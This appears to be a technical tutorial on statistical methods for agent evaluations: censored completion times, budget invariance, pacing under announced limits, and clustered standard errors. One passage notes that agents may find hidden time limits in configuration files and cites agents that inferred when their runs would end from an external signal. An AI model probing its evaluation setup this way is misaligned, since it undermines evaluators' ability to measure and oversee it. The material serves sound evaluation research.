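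Keeping the crashed attempts as censored runs solves this problem, and Kaplan-Meier gives 0.50 in large samples. But when tasks differ in length, the long ones crash more often, so they contribute more attempts. An analyst can avoid giving them extra weight by using only the first attempt of each planned run, but this discards data. If the harness can restore a run from a saved state, the run continues and its time offline doesn't count.

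Extending budgets is another risk. If a model runs short of tokens, an evaluator might repeat all of its runs with a larger budget. Budgets then depend on the model, so each model needs a separate estimate. Extending only the runs that looked close to finishing would be worse, because the runs observed late would be the most promising ones. The estimate would then be too high, for the same reason as with stuck runs.

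### Budgets based on predicted difficulty

Giving some tasks more time than others, as OWE-Bench does, can be a sensible use of computing resources. But if harder tasks get more time, budgets depend on how long the runs are likely to take.

Suppose an evaluator allows four hours for 100 runs on easy tasks and eight hours for 100 runs on hard ones. Eighty easy runs finish, and the evaluator stops the other 20. Twenty hard runs finish by hour 4 and another 20 by hour 8. The pooled estimate of the share finished by hour 8 is 0.625, within the range of 0.60 to 0.70 that the data allow. This estimate is correct only if a quarter of the stopped easy runs would have finished by hour 8, the same share as among the hard runs still going at hour 4. A higher share seems likely for easy tasks, so the estimate is probably too low. The error is small here because only 20 runs have unknown outcomes.

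Random choice within each level of difficulty would solve the problem. Lotan and colleagues developed a version of this for tasks that arrive one after another. Their system checks its prediction for a task with probability $\pi$, by running the agent up to the predicted number of interactions. Otherwise it doesn't run the agent. It chooses $\pi$ for each task based on the task and on earlier results, but never below a fixed minimum.

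This makes censoring depend on the task, so pooled pseudo-observations would be wrong. But given what the system knew when it chose $\pi$, the draw is unrelated to how the run would have gone. The minimum gives every task some chance of being observed. Both conditions for weighting therefore hold by design, so there is no need to estimate a censoring model.

Lotan and colleagues use the weights to estimate how often the agent needs more interactions than predicted, which they call a miss. An observed miss counts $1/\pi$ times. To make the result less erratic, they add a correction based on $\rho$, a model's guess at the chance of a miss:

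$$\tilde e=\frac{\text{observed miss}}{\pi}+\rho\left(1-\frac{\text{observed}}{\pi}\right).$$

Here "observed miss" and "observed" are each 1 or 0. With $\pi=0.25$ and $\rho=0.1$, a task the system didn't run gets the value 0.1. A task it ran gets −0.3 if the prediction held and 3.7 if it didn't. If the true chance of a miss is 0.2, the average is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 3.7) = 0.2. The average is right even though the guess of 0.1 was wrong, because the correction averages zero for any guess. Pseudo-observations have the same structure.

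They tested the system on software repairs, document searches and instruction-following tasks, aiming for predictions that hold 90% of the time. A simpler method, which used the weights but not the correction and chose $\pi$ in a more basic way, made predictions that were larger than necessary and held more than 90% of the time. In the software and search experiments, the full system came closer to 90% with smaller predictions. Its guarantee applies to the average over all tasks, so predictions for a particular kind of task could still fail more than 10% of the time.

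An evaluator could use the recorded values of $\pi$ to calculate weighted pseudo-observations and relate the outcomes to model features. But a run with $\pi=0.05$ counts 20 times, so a few such runs can dominate the result. The system also chooses each $\pi$ based on earlier results, so the runs are not independent, which violates an assumption of the usual standard errors. Fixing the probabilities for each difficulty level before the evaluation avoids this dependence, but the evaluator can then no longer shift resources towards the tasks that turn out to be most informative.

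## Agents that change their behaviour when they know the budget

An AI agent may work differently if its prompt gives it one hour instead of eight. It might skip its tests, submit a half-finished answer or give up, whereas a patient's tumour doesn't grow faster because a study is about to end. Combining runs with different budgets therefore requires a further assumption, called budget invariance, that the size of the budget doesn't change how the agent behaves before the limit.

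### What random budgets do not guarantee

Let $T(b)$ be the time at which a run would end, and $J(b)$ the kind of ending, if the evaluator gave the agent a budget of $b$ but never enforced it. For the estimators, budget invariance means that

$$P\{T(b)\le s,\;J(b)=k\}=P\{T(b')\le s,\;J(b')=k\}\quad\text{for all } s\le\min(b,b'),$$

for every kind of ending $k$ and for every agent configuration.

Random assignment makes the budget independent of both $T(4)$ and $T(8)$, so the runs with 4-hour and 8-hour budgets are alike at launch. This ensures independent censoring, but $T(4)$ and $T(8)$ can still differ.

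In an invented example, an evaluator runs two models 200 times each, randomly assigning half of each model's runs an announced budget of 4 hours and the other half 8 hours. One model, called the steady model, ignores the budget. The other, called the pacing model, works faster when the budget is shorter.

| Model | 4-hour budget: finished by 4 hours | 8-hour budget: finished by 4 hours | 8-hour budget: finished by 8 hours | Kaplan-Meier estimate at 8 hours |
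|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Pacing | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.70 |

For the pacing model, 80 of 200 runs finished by hour 4, and half of the runs followed beyond hour 4 finished by hour 8, so the estimated probability of finishing by hour 8 is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. With an 8-hour budget the two models are equally good, but their estimates differ by 5 points. A run that the evaluator stopped at 4 hours can't be treated as the first 4 hours of an 8-hour run, because the agent was hurrying. If short budgets made agents give up instead, the estimate would be too low.

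The problem can occur even when no run is censored. Suppose an agent always submits after three quarters of its budget, which is 3 hours with the short budget and 6 with the long one. In the combined data, half of the runs finish by hour 4, but this figure is just the share of runs with the short budget.

### Agents that pace themselves

Some real agents come close to this. Cole and colleagues ran six models on the OWE-Bench tasks with a series of time limits, starting at 1/128 of the full limit and doubling at each step. The Claude models stopped by themselves after about the same share of each limit. Their run times therefore roughly doubled when the limit doubled, so budget invariance fails. The ranking also depended on the limit, with the GPT models scoring highest when time was short and Claude Fable 5.2 at the full limit.

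*AgentTime* tested whether agents can control how long they work. Three agents attempted each of the 222 tasks three times, and the prompt asked for a different working time on each attempt, for example 1.25, 5 or 20 minutes. The agents were not told the actual cutoff, which was twice the longest time requested for that task. The table summarises the 1,991 runs.

| Agent | Ended within 5% of the request | Typical factor by which it missed | Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer |
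|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

An agent that ignored the request would have a 1 in the last column. Fable 5.1 came closest to this, but it adjusted much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when the prompt requested 10, for 12 minutes when it requested 40, and for 61 minutes when it requested 150. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code showed that most of the difference between the two agents came from the model rather than the harness.

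These results show that some agents can adjust their running time, but not that they would do so under an ordinary limit. A request to work for a full hour is a stronger instruction than a warning that the run will end after an hour. Agents can also fill the time without making progress. Of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent rechecked earlier work in 74 and went to sleep in 14 after it appeared to have finished. The completion time of such a run includes the waiting.

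### Early stopping with unused budget

Agents often stop long before their budget runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examined two benchmarks of long tasks. On AutoLab, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, at a median of 53% of the limit.

Early stopping alone doesn't show whether invariance holds. An agent that stops after 6 of 20 hours might have stopped after 6 hours with any larger budget, as invariance predicts, or it might always use 30% of its budget. Only an evaluation that varies the budget, as OWE-Bench did, can distinguish these possibilities.

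There are some hints that agents often stop for reasons other than the time limit. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, agents tended to stop just after submitting work for grading. Once the analysis accounted for the time since the last submission, recent improvement no longer predicted stopping. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that could check their remaining time, tokens and computing budget at any time. Both spent less than half their budget for calls to AI models. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again.

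The pattern can also depend on the size of the task. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models business tasks of increasing size, with an allowance of tool calls that grew with the task. Among runs in which the agent submitted a final answer that failed, 2.4% of those on the smallest tasks had completed less than a quarter of the goals with more than half of the allowance unused. On the largest tasks, the figure was 54.0%. These agents evidently did not use a constant share of their allowance, although the tasks changed along with it.

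Other agents run out of budget. In the original *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), time-outs made up 79% of unsolved runs and early exits 19%. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) observed both failures under the same announced budget of 5 million tokens. Their agents had to label millions of items and could check how many tokens remained. Of 60 runs, 21 used up their tokens, and eight of those delivered no output. The other 39 stopped by choice. One of them stopped with about 4.95 million tokens left because the agent had mistaken the first 49 items for the whole job.

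### What happens when the prompt mentions the budget

Two experiments varied what agents knew about a budget without changing the budget. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, gave a language model a limit of 230,000 output tokens to build simulations of electrical converters. In some runs, every tool result included the number of tokens used and remaining.

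| | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the limit | 10 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Stopped at the limit with a correct model already saved | 4 of 24 | 0 of 16 |
| Passed | 14 of 24 | 12 of 16 |

The second row shows how a notice can change completion times without changing the quality of the work. In four runs without the notice, the agent had already built a correct model but kept working until the harness stopped it. An agent that knows its tokens are running out can submit such a model in time. But the samples are small. Fisher's exact test on the combined counts gives P ≈ 0.08 for the drop in runs stopped at the limit, and the difference in passes was clearly not significant (P = 0.33).

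In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with smaller tasks. Over 5,835 runs, two small open models repaired short programs by submitting one candidate at a time. The main comparison had 544 runs per condition and a budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. A placebo condition enforced the budget but replaced the sentence announcing it with an irrelevant one of the same length.

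| Sentence in the prompt | Budget enforced | Solved | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget | no | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Irrelevant sentence | yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget | yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Announcing the enforced budget seems to help no more than adding an irrelevant sentence. Compared with saying nothing, the announcement helped by 4.4 points and the irrelevant sentence by 7.2, a difference of −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to 0.7). When the budget was stated but not enforced, the runs used six times the stated amount on average, so these models largely ignored it.

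This is evidence against a large effect on how often these models solve short tasks. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because an agent with only two attempts has little opportunity to pace itself. Nabi and colleagues also compared final success rates instead of completion times, so they would not have detected agents working faster without solving more tasks.

### How well agents keep track of a budget

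To pace its work, an agent has to know how much of the budget it has used and how much it still needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models estimate what they still need. They recorded runs that had no budget, then showed the same model each run up to a given turn and asked how many more tokens, or how much more money or time, it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

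The five models usually underestimated how much more they needed. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and usually recognised the failure only in the last 20%. Task ability correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with the quality of the estimates. An evaluator therefore can't assume that stronger models all respond to budgets in the same way, or that weaker ones don't respond at all. The estimates a model makes while rereading a run may also differ from those an agent acts on while working.

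*AgentTime* tested how well agents can estimate the time they have already used. Agents estimated the length of a finished run fairly accurately from their normal transcripts. Without timestamps and other time cues, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors rose to a factor of about 2.6.

Budget invariance is more plausible when the limit is hidden, mainly because the agent doesn't know the limit. Poor timekeeping is a weaker reason. It would make it harder for the agent to notice when it was near a limit it had guessed, but every transcript that the researchers examined contained time cues, such as the durations of tool calls, and agents can often check a clock. When the limit is announced, poor timekeeping may make the agent's response to it erratic without removing that response.

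### Testing budget invariance

An evaluator can test budget invariance by assigning budgets at random and comparing the completion curves before the shortest limit. With budgets of 4 and 8 hours, every run's outcome is known at each time up to hour 4, so the comparison needs only proportions. An ordinary regression can do it for any time $s$ up to 4 hours:

$$P(T\le s)=\alpha_s+\gamma_s\,\text{short}_i+X_i^{\top}\beta_s,$$

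where $\text{short}_i$ is 1 if run $i$ has the 4-hour budget. Under budget invariance, $\gamma_s$ is zero at every $s$. The times just before hour 4 are especially important, because that is when an agent with the short budget is most likely to hurry. Wiedmann and colleagues, who crossed three budgets with every other setting, could compare the first five minutes of 2,880 runs per budget in this way.

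The evaluator should compare correct and wrong endings separately, since a tight budget may turn correct answers into wrong ones without changing how many runs end. They should also compare the curves for each model, because the overall curves may match even if one model hurries and another gives up.

For the pacing model, the difference at hour 4 is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.33. A coin toss decided the budgets, so this difference is evidence that the budget changed the agent's behaviour, provided the evaluator otherwise treated the two groups alike, for example by running them on the same machines. Both groups get the same sentence with a different number, so the effect of merely adding a sentence, which complicated the repair experiment, cancels out.

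If the curves differ, the evaluator can't simply combine the 4-hour runs with the others. They can estimate the chance of finishing by 8 hours from the 8-hour runs alone. If they have reason to expect agents to hurry only in the last hour, they can also keep the 4-hour runs but treat them as stopped at hour 3. They should choose this cutoff before seeing the results, because a cutoff chosen to make the curves agree could hide a real difference.

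A result of no difference is only as informative as its interval is narrow. If about 40% of runs finish by hour 4, 100 runs per group give a margin of error of 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 740 runs per group. To judge whether a remaining difference matters, the evaluator can work out how much it would distort the combined estimate at 8 hours:

$$\text{error}=(1-r)\,\delta\,u.$$

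Here $r$ is the share of runs with the long budget, $\delta$ is the difference between the curves at hour 4, and $u$ is, among 8-hour runs unfinished at hour 4, the share still unfinished at hour 8. For the pacing model, the error is 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.05, as found above. An undetected difference of 14 points would cause an error of 3.5 points.

If the curves really agree for each model and kind of ending, the combined estimate is correct for agents with an 8-hour budget, because only the 8-hour runs determine what happens after hour 4. Budget invariance is easier to check than independent censoring, because the curves can be compared, while no record of times and endings can confirm independent censoring. But agreement between 4 and 8 hours doesn't show that the same agents would behave the same way with a 30-minute budget or no limit.

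### Hidden and announced limits

Hiding the limit prevents the agent from adjusting its behaviour to a known budget, so runs with different budgets are more likely to be comparable. However, hidden limits may not match real use. A user with a deadline would normally mention it, and an agent that doesn't know the limit may be stopped after saving a correct answer but before submitting it.

Hiding a limit can also fail, because an agent might find the time-out in a configuration file or know the benchmark's usual limit. *AgentTime* cites a public investigation of agents that used an external signal to work out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. An evaluator can search the transcripts for such attempts and run the same test on hidden budgets as on announced ones.

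Announced limits are more realistic, but their wording becomes part of what the evaluation measures. An agent told the total only once has to keep track of the time itself, unlike one told the remaining time at every turn. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares these two conditions in negotiations lasting 240, 300 or 360 seconds. If agents kept track of time well, the updates should make little difference. A third condition repeats the original total at every turn, which helps separate the effect of knowing the remaining time from the effect of being reminded of the limit.

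The evaluator can also announce one budget and enforce another. For example, the evaluator can tell every agent it has 8 hours and then stop a random half of the unfinished runs at hour 4 without warning. All agents have the same information until then, so the stopped runs are a fair sample of the first 4 hours of an 8-hour run. The result applies to agents that expect 8 hours, and the evaluator still saves compute. This works only if the agents don't learn that some runs end early.

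Sonthalia and colleagues did the reverse, repeating the 21 runs that had used up their tokens while still announcing a budget of 5 million tokens but no longer enforcing it. On a task of detecting AI-written text, Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. This design can show what an agent would do after its announced limit, the part of $T(b)$ that enforcement hides. But they repeated only runs that had hit the limit, so some of the improvement may come from giving unlucky runs a second chance.

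### The budget as a feature

If agents respond to announced budgets, the chance of a correct completion depends on two times, the target time $t$ and the budget $b$:

$$F_1(t;b)=P\{T(b)\le t,\;J(b)=1\}.$$

In the pacing model, assuming that all its answers are correct, the agent has a 0.50 chance of finishing a 4-hour assignment in time, $F_1(4;4)$, and a 0.30 chance of finishing an 8-hour assignment by the halfway point, $F_1(4;8)$. CheckerBench's results for shorter cutoffs are comparable to $F_1(4;8)$, because its agents all worked under a 50-minute limit. These results could understate what the same agents would achieve with an announced 10-minute limit.

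A user who will announce a deadline needs $F_1(b;b)$, the chance of a correct answer within the announced budget. An evaluator can then enter the budget in the regression as another feature:

$$F_1(b_i;b_i)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{pacing}_i+\beta_2\log_2(b_i/4)+\beta_3\,\text{pacing}_i\log_2(b_i/4).$$

Here $\text{pacing}_i$ is 1 for runs of the pacing model. Doubling the budget from 4 to 8 hours raises the steady model's chance by $\beta_2=0.35$ and the pacing model's by $\beta_2+\beta_3=0.15$. At 4 hours the pacing model is 20 points ahead ($\beta_1$), and at 8 hours the two are equal.

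Every run has a known outcome at its own budget unless something such as a crash interrupts it, so this regression doesn't need pseudo-observations. It still needs the terms that let the chance, and the effects of other features, vary with the budget. Without them, it would average over different budgets, as happened in the 400-run example when each run was scored at its own budget.

The regression can't estimate $F_1(8;4)$, the chance that an agent with an announced 4-hour budget would finish by hour 8, because the evaluator stopped all those runs at hour 4. Estimates for untested budgets, such as 16 hours, depend on the assumption that each doubling of the budget has the same effect.

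## Repeated runs, shared tasks and small numbers of models

The standard errors in the earlier examples assumed that all runs were independent. In real evaluations, an agent usually attempts each task several times, different models attempt the same tasks, and all runs of a model share its size and training. Six runs of one task therefore provide less information about a model than one run on each of six tasks.

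### How similar repeated runs are

In METR's six runs per task, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving each task on every run, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks.

The correlation between two runs of the same task measures this similarity. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task, which varies between tasks, and $\bar p$ is its average, the correlation is

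$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

With chances of 1, 0 and 0.5 for the three groups of tasks, the variance of $p$ is 1/6 and $r$ is 2/3. This estimate is rough because a task with a 90% chance of success yields six successes in a row about half the time, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 solved every time may have had a chance below 1.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, directly measured the correlation between runs on the same question. They ran seven models 64 times on each of 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools, and found correlations from 0.67 to 0.77. On GAIA's hardest level, the correlation was 0.63 for GPT-5 and 0.30 for GPT-4o, which succeeded in only 6.6% of its attempts.

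In METR's data on many AI models, runs of the same model on the same task also tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a statistical model that treats runs as independent once the task's length is known. It predicted that all of an AI model's runs on a task would agree in about 60% of cases, but they agreed in 83%.

Repeated runs can also differ a lot. In 42% of the combinations of task and configuration that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, only some of the five runs finished within the budget. The share was 18% for the astronomy questions and 72% for RNA folding. An evaluator should therefore estimate the correlation from their own runs instead of using a figure from another study.

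A shared task also makes completion times similar, even for different agents. Oliver, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, describe this with a frailty, an unobserved number $\theta$ that multiplies the hazard of finishing for every agent on a task:

$$P(T>t\mid\theta)=S(t)^{\theta}.$$

If half of an agent's runs are unfinished after an hour on a task with $\theta=1$, about 71% are unfinished after an hour on a task with $\theta=0.5$. All the other agents are also slower on the second task, so the agents' completion times are positively correlated across tasks.

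### What six runs per task are worth

Suppose an agent makes $m$ runs on each of $G$ tasks, and the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of its average outcome is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be with independent runs. With six runs per task and a correlation of 0.7, it is 1 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.5. An evaluation with 600 runs on 100 tasks is as informative as 600/4.5, or about 133, independent runs. If the agent finishes half of its runs, the standard error is 0.043, whereas a formula for independent runs would give 0.020.

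| Runs on each of 100 tasks | Total runs | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 118 |
| 6 | 600 | 133 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 140 |
| no limit | no limit | 143 |

Adding tasks lowers the standard error much more than adding runs of the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which differences between tasks account for five sixths of the variance. Spreading the runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%. Repeated runs still show how consistent an agent is, and they are the only way to add data once an evaluator has used every available task.

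The design effect does not apply to every coefficient. When an evaluator runs each task with the reasoning mode both on and off, the task's difficulty affects both results and largely cancels in their difference. Suppose that runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.7 within a mode and 0.6 between modes, and that about half of the runs finish in either mode. For 600 runs on 100 tasks, the standard error of the reasoning effect then depends on how the evaluator assigned the modes:

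| Assignment | Correct standard error | Standard error assuming independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each task has three runs with the mode on and three with it off | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| Half the tasks have six runs with the mode on, the others six with it off | 0.087 | 0.041 |

Ignoring the shared tasks makes the interval too wide with the first assignment and much too narrow with the second. If the mode helps on some tasks and hurts on others, the correlation between modes falls and pairing narrows the interval less.

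### Clustering by task

A cluster is a group of runs whose outcomes are related, here all runs of one task. To allow for clusters, the analyst changes only how the sandwich variance adds up the runs. With $A$ as before and $u_i$ again standing for run $i$'s contribution to the estimating equation, it becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\beta)=A^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_{g}U_gU_g^{\top}\Bigr)A^{-1},\qquad U_g=\sum_{i\in g}u_i.$$

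The inner sum covers all runs of task $g$, at all target times. Squaring it adds the products between runs of the same task, which account for the correlation between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model benchmarks and describes the clustering adjustment as a sliding scale. Each task counts as one observation if its runs always agree, and the result is the same as without clustering if the runs are unrelated.

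The pseudo-observations themselves stay the same. Logan, Zhang and Klein (2011), in *Marginal Models for Clustered Time-to-Event Data with Competing Risks Using Pseudovalues*, extended the method to clustered data, and the calculation still leaves out one individual at a time, not a whole cluster. The regression is the step that accounts for the clusters. In R, with a column `task` in the table of runs, the analysis for eight hours is:

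```r
library(survival)
library(survey)

km <- survfit(Surv(hours, ended) ~ 1, data = runs)
runs$done8 <- 1 - pseudo(km, times = 8)

by_task <- svydesign(ids = ~task, weights = ~1, data = runs)
svyglm(done8 ~ large + reasoning, design = by_task)
```

Some tasks are variants of one another, and a model that can solve one variant can often solve the rest. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, so it is safer to cluster by family.

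*Semiparametric marginal regression for clustered competing risks data*, a paper on medical data, used simulations to compare a method designed for clusters with an earlier one that ignored them. The earlier method gave biased estimates and standard errors that were too small, so its confidence intervals missed the true values too often.

The bias came from cluster sizes that were related to the outcome. This can happen with agents when an evaluator repeats difficult tasks more often. If 50 easy tasks have two runs each and a success rate of 80%, and 50 hard tasks have eight runs each and a success rate of 20%, the average over runs is 32%, but the average over tasks is 50%. Clustered standard errors do not correct this, because the estimate is still an average over runs rather than over tasks.

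*Adjusting for informative cluster size in pseudo-value based regression approaches* (Anyaso-Samuel and Datta, 2022) studies the problem for pseudo-observations. One of its examples is tooth survival, where each patient is a cluster and patients who start with more teeth also tend to keep them longer. Weighting each individual by 1 divided by its cluster's size gives every cluster the same influence. An analyst can apply these weights when estimating the overall probability, when fitting the regression, or both. When the overall estimate is weighted, the usual leave-one-out formula gives nonsensical values, so the paper replaces it with one that leaves out both single individuals and whole clusters. If no outcome is missing, either formula returns the observed outcomes, so only weights in the regression can change the answer from 32% to 50%.

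### When tasks and models are both shared

Clustering by task treats runs of different tasks as unrelated. But if a model has an unusual weakness, such as losing track of long command outputs, it affects that model's runs on many tasks. This isn't a problem when choosing between two particular models, because their weaknesses should count in the comparison and only the tasks are a sample from something larger. An analysis of whether large models in general finish more often also has to treat the models as a sample.

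*DeltaScience* (2026) is a benchmark of 65 scientific problems with five runs per configuration. To compare particular configurations, it draws 65 tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the scores, and repeats this 5,000 times. Each drawn task keeps the results of all configurations, which preserves the pairing. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6.2 Sol on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 10.5.

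For pseudo-observation regression, each round of such a bootstrap should draw whole tasks, recalculate the pseudo-observations and refit the regression. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests agents on engineering design, draws tasks and then draws runs at random within each one. The second step makes the interval slightly too wide, because drawing whole tasks already captures the variation between runs and some of it is then counted twice.

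*PhysDesignBench* also reports an interval with the set of tasks held fixed, which for Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs only from 0.305 to 0.326. This interval shows how much the score would vary if the same agent repeated the same tasks, but it doesn't include the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind.

To generalise to other models as well as other tasks, an analyst can use two-way clustering:

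$$\widehat V=\widehat V_{\text{task}}+\widehat V_{\text{model}}-\widehat V_{\text{task and model}}.$$

Each term is a sandwich variance with different clusters. $\widehat V_{\text{task}}$ includes every pair of runs that share a task, and $\widehat V_{\text{model}}$ every pair that share a model. Pairs that share both appear twice, so the last term subtracts them once. This formula needs many tasks and many models, but most evaluations have few models.

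### What goes wrong with few clusters

The sandwich variance estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves, so with only a few clusters the estimate is unreliable and, on average, too small. Suppose an analyst estimates an average outcome using the basic formula and the usual multiplier of 1.96, and the true task averages follow a normal distribution. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true value 94% of the time with 50 tasks, 90% with 10 tasks and only 81% with 4 tasks, regardless of the number of runs per task.

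Clustering by model can fail completely. The 400-run example had one small and one large model, and the regression forces each model's residuals to add up to zero, so the clustered standard error of the size coefficient is also zero. The software would report the difference of 27 percentage points at eight hours as exact, even though one model of each size provides no information about how much models of the same size vary.

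Uneven cluster sizes can also make tests unreliable. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated data with 50 clusters of very different sizes. Some standard tests gave false positives far more often than the intended 5% of the time, particularly when only a few clusters received the treatment. Methods that leave out one whole cluster at a time were more reliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared methods for calculating intervals on small benchmarks with clustered questions. Of these, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave adequate intervals.

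For a feature that varies within each task, such as reasoning mode, a sign-flip test avoids estimating the variance. For each task, the analyst subtracts the average pseudo-observation with reasoning off from the average with it on. The analyst then randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times, averaging them across tasks each time. If the mode has no effect on any task and the evaluator assigned modes and budgets at random, either sign is equally likely, so the observed average should be typical of the sign-flipped averages. The pseudo-observations stay the same when the mode labels change because their calculation did not use the mode.

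With four tasks, the test has 16 possible patterns of signs, so its two-sided P value cannot be lower than 2/16, or 0.125, even if the mode helped on all four. The test needs at least six tasks to produce a P value below 0.05.

Wiedmann and colleagues had 8,640 main runs but only four tasks, so it is sensible to treat the tasks as fixed and report results for each one. They did this for the effect on scores, using three of the tasks, and found that the amount of information given to the agent mattered most on all three. Agreement across three quite different tasks is useful evidence, but it would be wrong to calculate its standard error as if it came from thousands of independent runs.

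### Features that differ only between models

An evaluator can switch a reasoning mode on or off while keeping the model and task the same. Every task then provides a comparison, so the precision of the estimated effect for that model depends mainly on the number of tasks. Model size, however, is the same in all of a model's runs, so the sample size for estimating the effect of size is the number of models.

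Suppose models of the same size have different chances of finishing by eight hours, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, because their developers trained them differently. An evaluator compares three small models with three large ones. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error of the size effect is

$$0.10\times\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac13}=0.082.$$

With six models, the 95% interval extends about 23 points on either side of the estimate. For a 27-point effect, like the one in the 400-run example, the interval would only just exclude zero.

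Models of similar size can differ in score and cost. Wiedmann and colleagues repeated their experiments with Step-3.7-Flash, which they considered comparable to their medium-sized Qwen model. It came closer to the specialist models' scores than the Qwen model did, at about half the cost per run. METR's dataset, as Nguyen and Fithian analysed it, has 228 tasks and thousands of runs, but only 26 models. A regression with model size, release year, training method and developer as features would therefore have few models for each coefficient.

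Many of these features also change together. Suppose two small models from 2025 each finish 30% of their runs and two large models from 2026 each finish 60%. The 30-point difference could come from size, better training data and methods in 2026, or both. More runs of the same four models cannot separate these explanations, but testing a small model from 2026 would help.

With more models, the features may be less strongly correlated, but their effects are still hard to separate. In a linear regression, a correlation of $\rho$ between two features multiplies the standard error of each coefficient by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, if the residual variance stays the same. If size and release date have a correlation of 0.9, their standard errors are 2.3 times as large. Leaving out release date reduces the standard error for size, but the size coefficient then includes part of the effect of newer training.

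METR's best-known chart plots time horizons against release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the upward trend is an observed pattern that the statistical model didn't assume. But we can't tell from the trend which of the many changes between older and newer models produced it.

The table shows which coefficients an analyst can interpret as causal, assuming that the conditions on censoring and budgets also hold.

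| Feature | How it varies | Interpretation of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode, prompt, information given | the evaluator changes it for the same model on the same tasks | effect of the change, for these models |
| Harness | the evaluator runs the same model in each harness | effect of the whole harness, not of any one part |
| Model size | differs between models | association, unless the models differ only in size |
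| Training method | differs between models | association, unless the developer changed only the method |
| Release date | differs between models | association with everything that changed over time |

A developer can sometimes provide the missing comparison by training several models that are the same except for one feature. The three Qwen models in Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments belong to one family and differ in size, which removes some differences between developers. But there are only three, and their results are weak evidence of how size matters in another family.

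Even a clearly causal effect may not carry over to other models. With the closed model Claude Sonnet 5, the time budget, rather than the information given to the agent, had the largest effect on scores. A regression that pools several models and includes one coefficient for the budget would average over such differences. The number of models also limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate how much a reasoning mode helps models in general, because the mode's effect can differ from model to model.

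### Effects on an average and effects on one task

Regression on pseudo-observations estimates a population-average effect, which is how a feature changes the average chance across all tasks. This can differ from the effect on a single task. Because the logit link is not collapsible, the two differ even when the odds ratio is the same for every task.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a reasoning mode multiplies the odds of finishing by 4 on each of them:

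| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 0.80 | 0.94 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Hard task | 0.20 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Average over tasks | 0.50 | 0.72 | 2.6 | 0.22 |

The population-average odds ratio is 2.6, or a coefficient of 0.95 on the logit scale, while the task-specific coefficient is 1.39. Both are correct, but the first measures the mode's effect on the average probability across tasks, and the second measures its effect within a task. The population-average coefficient would also change if the benchmark had a different mix of tasks, even if the mode's effect on each task stayed the same. With the identity link, the population-average effect of 0.22 is the average of the task effects, 0.14 and 0.30.

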